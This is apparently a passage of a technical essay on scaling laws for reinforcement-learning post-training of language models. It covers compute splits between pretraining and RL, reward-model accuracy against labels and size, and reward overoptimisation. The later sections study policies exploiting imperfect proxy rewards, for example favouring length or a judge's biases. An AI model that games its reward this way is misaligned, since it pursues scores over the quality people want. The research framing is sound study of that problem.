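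The number of problems per batch (P) mattered less than the number of rollouts per problem (n). On the easy set, validation reward varied by 1.9% across values of P and by 9.2% across values of n. On the hard set, the two ranges were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing n based on the compute budget, keeping P as small as stable training allows, and using the remaining compute for updates. Khatri's team had found that changing how a fixed batch was split between problems and rollouts made almost no difference, but they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts per problem.

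### At most one bit per rollout

A pass-or-fail reward can carry very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \ \text{bits}$$

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information on average, 1 bit, when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%, where the model needs about 88 rollouts to learn one bit. The 100,000-GPU-hour run made 7,400 updates with 2,048 rollouts each, so its rewards carried at most about 15 million bits, or less than 2 megabytes.

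During pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer for every token. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, it learns less than 1 bit from a rollout that may run to 10,000 tokens, or a million for long software tasks. Ord concludes that switching to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

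John Schulman made a similar argument in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* and tested one consequence. If rewards carry so little information, a model should need very few trainable parameters to absorb it. LoRA freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, for at most 320,000 bits of reward. The smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million parameters, learned as well as training the whole network. In supervised training on large datasets, small versions of LoRA did worse than training the whole network, as the argument predicts. The experiment shows that the changes reinforcement learning makes can fit in few parameters, but it doesn't measure how much information the model absorbed.

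The bound on information is correct, but it is a poor guide to how much a model improves. The 3 bits per token include detail that no model could predict, and in the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, above the floor. Ord also points out that much of the information in text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Grading partial success would supply more than one bit per rollout, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

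*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning has succeeded in language models despite this inefficiency. One common answer is that it brings out abilities the model already has. Picking one of a million existing strategies takes only 20 bits of information, whereas learning a new one from scratch could take far more. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement this explains. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning concentrated a model on answers it could already produce, while Khatri and colleagues cite one in which long training led to new solution strategies. Cheng's team improved results on problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row, but this doesn't prove the model couldn't solve them, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row about a quarter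 of the time.

Ord suggests that a drawback of reinforcement learning will be narrower progress, with large gains on the tasks that developers train for and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. The essay does not test this hypothesis.

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement-learning compute improves a model compared with letting it write longer answers in use. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute gives the same gain as 100 times as much compute in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Khatri's curves give another reason to doubt that the ratio is fixed. Doubling reinforcement-learning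 compute raises the pass rate a great deal near the midpoint of a curve but adds almost nothing near the ceiling unless the developer also changes the model, the problems or the training method.

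## How should one budget be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, a larger model raised the ceiling on reinforcement learning more than any other change. But a larger model also takes more compute to pretrain. A developer with one budget for both stages has to choose three things: the number of parameters N, the number of pretraining tokens D, and the compute for reinforcement learning, C_RL. If R is the pass rate at the end of training, the problem is

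$$\max_{N,\,D,\,C_{\text{RL}}} R(N, D, C_{\text{RL}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 6ND + C_{\text{RL}} = C$$

At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other leaves the pass rate unchanged. Writing C_pre for the pretraining compute, 6ND, this condition becomes

$$\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{\partial R/\partial \ln C_{\text{RL}}}{\partial R/\partial \ln C_{\text{pre}}}$$

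For example, if 1% more pretraining compute would raise the pass rate four times as much as 1% more reinforcement-learning compute, reinforcement learning should get 20% of the budget.

### Thirty-six chess runs

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured pretraining and reinforcement learning together. The researchers chose chess because even small language models can learn it and a program can check every move. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection of games held 54 billion tokens, at four tokens per move.

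The team then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles with written reasoning that contained only possible continuations in chess notation. Finally, it trained them by reinforcement learning with GRPO on other puzzles, each with a single correct solution. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move and 0 otherwise. Each rollout token took about 10N FLOPs instead of the usual 8N because the team also compared the policy with a fixed reference copy.

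The team took models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, pretrained with different amounts of compute, and gave each one 1,000 to 5,000 updates of reinforcement learning, for a total of 36 combinations. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as that budget grew. At small budgets, extra reinforcement learning could not make up for weak pretraining. At larger budgets, the model was already good enough that further pretraining added less.

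These shares apply when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When Shen's team counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from under 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model already favoured. So a developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best should probably put more of the budget into pretraining.

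### From pretraining loss to pass rate

The team's main finding is that pretraining loss predicts how well a model does after reinforcement learning. When they compared models at the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute, those with lower loss nearly always had higher pass rates. The rank correlation was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss alone was enough for a good prediction, without considering model size separately, even though a larger model gets fewer rollouts from the same compute.

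Their joint law adds the effect of more reinforcement learning:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,D)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{10^{20}}, \qquad f(L) \approx 0.03 + 130\,e^{-12.85L}$$

Here L is the pretraining loss, f is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase in that compute. The pass rate is for puzzles of intermediate difficulty, because the stronger models had almost stopped improving on the easy ones. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 nats raises f from 24% to 43%.

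The gain g grows with the logarithms of D and N, and more strongly with D. In fits that each left out one model size, ten times the pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while ten times the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. More pretraining text therefore both lowers the loss and speeds up improvement afterwards.

The law has no ceiling. The team derived it as a straight-line approximation to the early part of Khatri's S-shaped curve because most of their runs were too short to level off. Only the 20-million-parameter runs lasted long enough for the team to fit a ceiling. Those ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

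### The search over budgets

To find the best split, Shen and colleagues combined the joint law with Hoffmann's three-term formula, refitted to chess. They considered 13 model sizes, from 20 million to 2 billion parameters, and 260 compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs. For each size and budget, they calculated the pass rate for about 400 ways of dividing the budget.

The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20%, at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, to about 28% for 680 million parameters. This rise follows from the law, in which pretraining loss flattens as it nears its floor. Each further 1% increase in pretraining compute therefore eventually helps less, while every tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds the same amount. But a real learning curve bends towards its ceiling, so the best share might stop rising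 at budgets where reinforcement-learning runs are long enough to level off.

The best split of pretraining compute between parameters (N) and data (D) was close to the one that minimises pretraining loss. This follows almost directly from the form of the law, because N and D affect the pass rate mainly through the loss and have only a weak separate effect on g. The result supports Hoffmann's method more than the ratio of twenty tokens per parameter. In the chess fit, the exponents were 0.40 for parameters and 0.68 for data, so the best N grows as C^0.63 and the best D as C^0.37. The best models used more than twenty tokens per parameter over the range tested, though the ratio moved closer to twenty as compute grew.

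The 36 runs are measured, but the shares of 20% and 28% come from the fitted law. Pretraining used at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and reinforcement learning about 10²⁰, so the top of the searched range is roughly six times the compute of the largest runs. Within the measured range, the law's best pass rates closely matched those of the runs. When the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. When they left out every 680-million-parameter run, the error for that size was 4.8 points, and predictions for 1 or 2 billion parameters could be worse. The pass rate changes little near the best share, although the range of good shares moves upward as the budget grows.

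The training settings could have shifted the shares too. The team used 8 rollouts per puzzle throughout, but Cheng and colleagues found that the best number rises with the budget. The best share for reinforcement learning at large budgets might therefore be larger than the law predicts. The fine-tuning stage was also weakened by a missing adjustment for longer inputs, mostly in small models, so the shares at small budgets are less certain.

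Shen's team found some of the same patterns in a smaller experiment on mathematics. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and applied the same later training to 14 checkpoints. Again, checkpoints with lower loss had higher pass rates, and those with longer pretraining improved faster. Because the team used only one model size, they could not test the split between parameters and tokens. They also warn against treating the chess numbers as predictions for ordinary language models.

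### Starting from a finished model

Many developers start from an open model that someone else has pretrained, so their budget covers reinforcement learning alone. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, asked which size to choose in that case. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, running each configuration three times. The share of held-out problems that a model got wrong fell as a power of reinforcement-learning compute:

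$$1 - R \;\propto\; C_{\text{RL}}^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{k_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The exponent k rises with model size but approaches a limit, k_max. Fits to the models without instruction tuning, up to 32 billion parameters, gave k_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. These values predicted the learning rate of the 72-billion-parameter model well.

| Parameters | Exponent k | Errors removed by ten times the compute |
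|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 25% |

Larger models also started with higher pass rates, so they usually did better for the same compute. The exception was the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, which was behind the 32-billion-parameter model early on because the same compute gave it fewer updates. A law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, though with a lower limit on k.

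This comparison leaves out the compute used for pretraining. On the same amount of text, a 72-billion-parameter model takes 2.25 times as much compute to pretrain as a 32-billion-parameter one, so Tan's results do not show that a developer whose budget covers both stages should choose the larger model. Tan's power law, like Shen's law, has no ceiling below a perfect score. An alternative formula in the appendix levels off, but Tan and colleagues left several parts of it undetermined.

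Reusing problems works well when they are scarce. With the total number of training examples fixed, going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant damage, although going through it 100 times led to overfitting. Pretraining text loses much of its value after far fewer passes. A likely reason is that the model writes new answers each time it sees a problem, so it still gets new training data when problems are repeated.

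The improvement carried over to other mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to competition questions, but hardly to code or science. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse. This fits Ord's suggestion that reinforcement learning brings narrower progress than pretraining. A developer who mainly wants better code may therefore gain little from spending compute on reinforcement learning in mathematics, whereas a better pretrained model is a better starting point for both code and mathematics. The evidence covers training on mathematics alone, and a mixture of tasks could give broader gains.

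### Does a larger model always win?

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held reinforcement-learning compute roughly constant and asked how best to use it. They divided it into three parts:

$$C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{rollouts}} + C_{\text{updates}} + C_{\text{feedback}}$$

The last part is the compute for scoring answers, which is negligible when a simple rule checks the result but large when another network reads each step of the reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using LoRA and budgets of roughly 1.1 to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

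With the 3-billion-parameter model and rule-based rewards, the run with the highest reward spent about 72% of its compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter network scored the reasoning, the share was about 44%, because scoring used part of the budget. The runs with the highest accuracy on standard tests often had more updates than the runs that a separate judge rated best for reasoning quality.

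A larger model gets fewer updates from the same budget. Wilhelm and Kao found that the best model size depends on the budget, the reward and the test. Tan's team, by contrast, found that larger models were usually better in this size range, and saw the advantage of extra updates only between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Tan's results are better evidence on this point than Wilhelm and Kao's. Judging by their schedule, Wilhelm and Kao's 7-billion-parameter runs made only about 10 to 30 updates, and all their models wrote just two answers to each problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, at least half of those pairs would, on average, teach the model nothing. The best accuracies for the five reward systems ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% on 500 questions, and the sampling error on such a test is about 2 points. No curve based on the share of compute spent on updates predicted reward better than assuming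 the same reward for every split. Their accounting is still useful, because two runs with equal total compute can produce very different amounts of learning.

### The shares that developers disclose

Few developers publish enough information to calculate their actual split. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. These growth figures don't show what share of each model's total compute went to reinforcement learning.

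DeepSeek's figure is in GPU-hours, while Shen's shares are in FLOPs, and generation takes more GPU time per FLOP. With the factor of 12 estimated from Khatri's setup, a run that uses 20% of its FLOPs for reinforcement learning uses about 44% of its GPU time for it. A developer who pays by the hour should use fewer FLOPs for reinforcement learning. The balance condition depends on percentage gains, so the best share of GPU-hours would stay near 20%, which is only about 7% of the FLOPs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's share was well below even that, but chess is too different from language for the chess result to show that DeepSeek used too little reinforcement learning.

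Cursor's product page, *Composer*, gives a much higher figure. It attributes 85% of the compute in the coding model Composer 2.5 to training added on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is 5.7 times the compute used for the base model. Cursor says the added training included further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so 85% is an upper limit on the share for reinforcement learning. Cursor's problem also differed from Shen's, because Moonshot had already trained the base model. Cursor has to divide the budget between both stages for its next model, which it is training from scratch with ten times the total compute.

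Other developers describe large reinforcement-learning runs without saying what share of the total budget they used. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for models with 3 trillion parameters on clusters of 10,000 accelerators. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, which had already had a great deal of it, raised scores on many coding benchmarks by 5 to 6 points. A model may therefore be able to improve beyond one developer's final score, since another developer can bring new problems and methods.

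Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports gains that grew with the logarithm of compute over thousands of updates, the same pattern as in Shen's law. Microsoft trained a model with 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, about 860 per active parameter. It chose this split over the one that minimises pretraining loss because it wanted a small model for heavy use. Shen's search does not account for this because it leaves out the cost of serving users.

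An account of the final run alone leaves out the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* draws on stock-market filings from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If developing a reinforcement-learning recipe takes more trial runs than developing a pretraining recipe, reinforcement learning's share of all research compute is higher than its share of the final run. The cost of this work is also rising. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the shrinking access to full-scale post-training with the state of pretraining at the start of 2023.

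## How far do more preference labels and larger reward models help?

A program can mark a mathematics answer, but not a story, a summary or a piece of advice. For such tasks, developers show people two outputs, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons, M, are the data that limit this process.

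### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into predicted choices, gives the probability that people prefer output A to output B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training minimises the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the choice a person made. If output A scores 2.0 and output B scores 0.5, the model gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. A model that gives both outputs the same score has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Only the difference between scores affects the probability. Elo ratings use the same rule, with one unit of score worth about 174 Elo points.

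Researchers often report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred output higher. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is out of reach because people disagree about which output is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 73% to 76% from earlier projects.

### Accuracy against labels and size

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on fewer than 100,000 comparisons of how helpful two chatbot replies were. Accuracy roughly followed

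$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\ln\frac{N}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\ln\frac{M}{80{,}000}$$

Using ten times as many labels adds 3.5 percentage points, while using ten times as many parameters adds 1.6. By this fit, a developer would need about 140 times as many parameters to match the effect of ten times as many labels. The formula must eventually fail because it rises without limit.

It failed sooner on a second dataset, which compared summaries. Accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and no simple formula fit the results. The researchers suspected this was related to the summaries having come from a model with 6 billion parameters.

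Shen, Sharma and Qin found that the value of extra labels depends on the dataset. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. Accuracy improved most on a safety dataset, by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% each time the amount of data doubled, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. These gains were measured on held-out pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, a broader test, more data often didn't help and sometimes lowered scores, and training on 10,000 examples from the safety dataset worked better than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's data.

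Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the damage from bad labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The flipped labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but seldom reversed which output scored higher.

### Millions of comparisons

Paying people to label tens of millions of pairs is too expensive, so larger studies get preferences from other sources. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on a single pass through these pairs.

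The benefit of more preference pairs depended on what the test measured. On tests of spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, loss fell as a power law in the number of pairs for every model size. On questions with a correct answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but the smallest model did not improve on any of these tests. On tests of people's or AI judges' overall preferences, loss soon stopped falling, or rose, at every model size.

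Wang and colleagues attribute part of this failure to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer and only 57% of pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, but some of the tests still rewarded long answers. After the team corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests, but more data still didn't help.

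Forum votes were more useful as a first stage of training. After fine-tuning on 7,000 ordinary comparisons alone, the largest model correctly predicted 64.8% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Training it on forum votes first raised this to 66.7%. When the model was fine-tuned on a different set of 800,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.9%.

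Cleaning the labels can matter more than adding parameters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small set, and language models used those examples as a guide to label or filter the rest.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices | Average over seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron (2024) | 70 billion | 64.2% | 71.6% |
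| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 70.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 75.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 4 billion | 69.5% | 77.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 70.6% | 79.3% |

The smallest Skywork model roughly matches a model more than 100 times its size. Among models trained on the same cleaned data, scores on the Arena choices still rise by about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. That is three times the rate in Anthropic's fit, although the tests differ.

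Reward models can also use more compute per judgement. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their best 14-billion-parameter version averaged 79.6% on three benchmarks, ahead of ordinary reward models with 70 billion parameters (78.8%) and 340 billion (77.1%).

### How far the policy has moved

All these accuracies come from fixed sets of outputs. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes and starts to produce outputs unlike those that people compared. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the cross-entropy loss of language models. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, then

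$$K = \text{average of } \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \text{ over outputs } y \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

For example, if the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the starting policy writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If u is an output's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1, selection multiplies its probability density by nu^(n−1). The average of ln u among selected outputs is −1/n, so

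$$K = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 is therefore about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and the best of 60,000 about 10 nats.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

People would take too long to judge the quality of the very large number of outputs needed to see where optimisation goes wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both its reward and the gold reward.

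The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. That fall is overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gold reward relative to the starting policy, the curves followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the policy improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement decays.

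Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b} \qquad\qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning, a − b ln d − b = 0, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1} \qquad\qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward at a distance of a/2b, though a caption in the paper gives a/2b as the reward itself. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 samples. Halving b would double the peak reward and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

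Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. For best-of-n, both *a* and *b* changed smoothly with proxy size, and for reinforcement learning the team could keep *a* fixed and vary only *b*. They could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

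Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new gold rewards well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, although the 60-fold increase in n raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning formula has less support because they picked it after trying several others. It also can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

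KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalising KL divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping early.

### Why the gold reward falls

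Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both have Gaussian distributions. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise, and the average gold gain is

$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\text{variance of gold}}{\text{variance of gold} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those in the training comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

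Fresh labels should therefore help, because they cover the outputs the policy now produces. If a developer retrains the reward model k times during training, and a and b stay the same each time, the reinforcement-learning formula implies an extra gold reward of bd ln k. Gao's team derived this but didn't test it.

### The first two thousand comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. More passes over the same labels barely helped. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. When training language models on text, by contrast, up to about four passes over the same data are almost as useful as new data.

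Above the threshold, more labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, and larger proxy reward models generally improved faster. But the coefficients a and b did not change with the number of labels in any simple way, so the 2022 study has no scaling law for label count as it does for proxy size.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts a score computed from the policy itself into the Bradley–Terry formula:

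$$r(y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

λ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Training on comparisons changes the policy directly, so there is no separate proxy reward for it to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of λ each. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The models still overoptimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost at once, and the largest was more resistant. With a loose limit on KL divergence, the policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons, and training on the rest made them worse.

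Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, which Gao's team had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data can't distinguish between the two.

### A law for the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law for M. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. Whatever method a developer uses to learn from M comparisons, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

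$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The argument rests on how good the best of many random draws can be. Let Z be the largest of m Gaussian draws, measured from their mean. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most the sum of e^(t × draw) over all m draws, and each term in that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{average of } Z \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

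The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln m)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln m). This value grows slowly with m because very high draws are extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution.

M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only average quality. The policy can therefore do no better than choose between the best of about 2pM draws and an average response. The average response accounts for the 1 in the formula.

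The limit from KL divergence has the same form, with K in place of ln m. Picking the best of n responses takes roughly ln n nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K responses. Picking a good but rare response requires both enough KL budget to reach it and enough information to identify it, and whichever is scarcer sets the limit.

A simple procedure comes close to this limit. It ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. For large budgets, this reaches at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper bound. The same growth holds when labels are noisy.

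### Setting the KL budget

The formula suggests raising the KL budget in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further than the labels can guide it. Once pM is large, ten times as many labels justifies about 2.3 more nats, whatever p is. Nobody knows p for real prompts, though, so the formula can't be used to set the starting budget.

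Past that point the bound is flat, whereas Gao's gold rewards fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that the limit can nearly be reached with an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the average gold reward. Real reward models extrapolate badly to unfamiliar outputs, so exceeding the budget does more harm than the theory implies.

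### The test with a larger judge

The judge, or gold reward model, had 70 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. The team trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

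They then fitted the peak rewards with a straight line in four different functions of M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and noise-free labels, the fits explained these shares of the variation:

| Function of M | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between √(ln M) and ln M. The two were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, and ln M fit slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better by a small but significant margin. The law also held when the team replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and when noise changed a third of the labels.

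The theory is only loosely linked to this experiment. In the theory, a comparison carries no information about responses it doesn't mention, but every test response in the experiment was new, so all of the gain came from generalisation, which the theory covers only through the stand-in constant p. The fitted lines also have a free intercept that the formula lacks. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so a training set of 600 comparisons covered only two prompts, while one of 300,000 covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of labels.

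The proxies trained on 600 comparisons fit the same smooth curve as the others, with no sign of Gao's threshold at 2,000 comparisons. The threshold may therefore depend on the starting language model.

### What a hundred times the labels buys

Suppose a developer goes from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 and raises the KL budget to match. If p is close to 1, the attainable gain grows by a factor of about

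$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 300{,}000}{\ln 3{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.61}{8.01}} \approx 1.25$$

or 25%. The first tenfold increase adds 13% and the second 11%. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the same calculation with the full bound gives 45%, because the developer starts with so few useful comparisons. If the KL budget stays at 5 nats, the bound doesn't move at all for p near 1, since 3,000 comparisons were already enough to use it up.

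In the corrected three-term formula for pretraining, by contrast, a hundred times the tokens removes 81% of the data penalty, and halving the penalty takes less than seven times the tokens. Doubling the gain attainable with 3,000 comparisons would take 3,000⁴ of them, or 81 trillion. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, since the data penalty shrinks towards zero and the gain has no fixed ceiling. Even so, a developer who already has a few hundred thousand comparisons can expect little from collecting more of the same kind. Cleaner labels, a larger reward model or fresh comparisons of the current policy's outputs look like better uses of the money.

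### Synthetic judges and real people

Both Gao's and Aouad's laws describe how well a proxy stands in for another network, which itself predicts people's preferences imperfectly. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model in the table above, an earlier relative of Aouad's judge, agreed with 64.2% of Chatbot Arena choices. *DualEval* (2026) reports that a public reward model picked the same winner as people in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, which no judge could remove. But if a judge is biased towards, say, confident answers, training on more of its labels will make the proxy reproduce that bias more exactly, and this will register as an improvement when measured by the gold reward.

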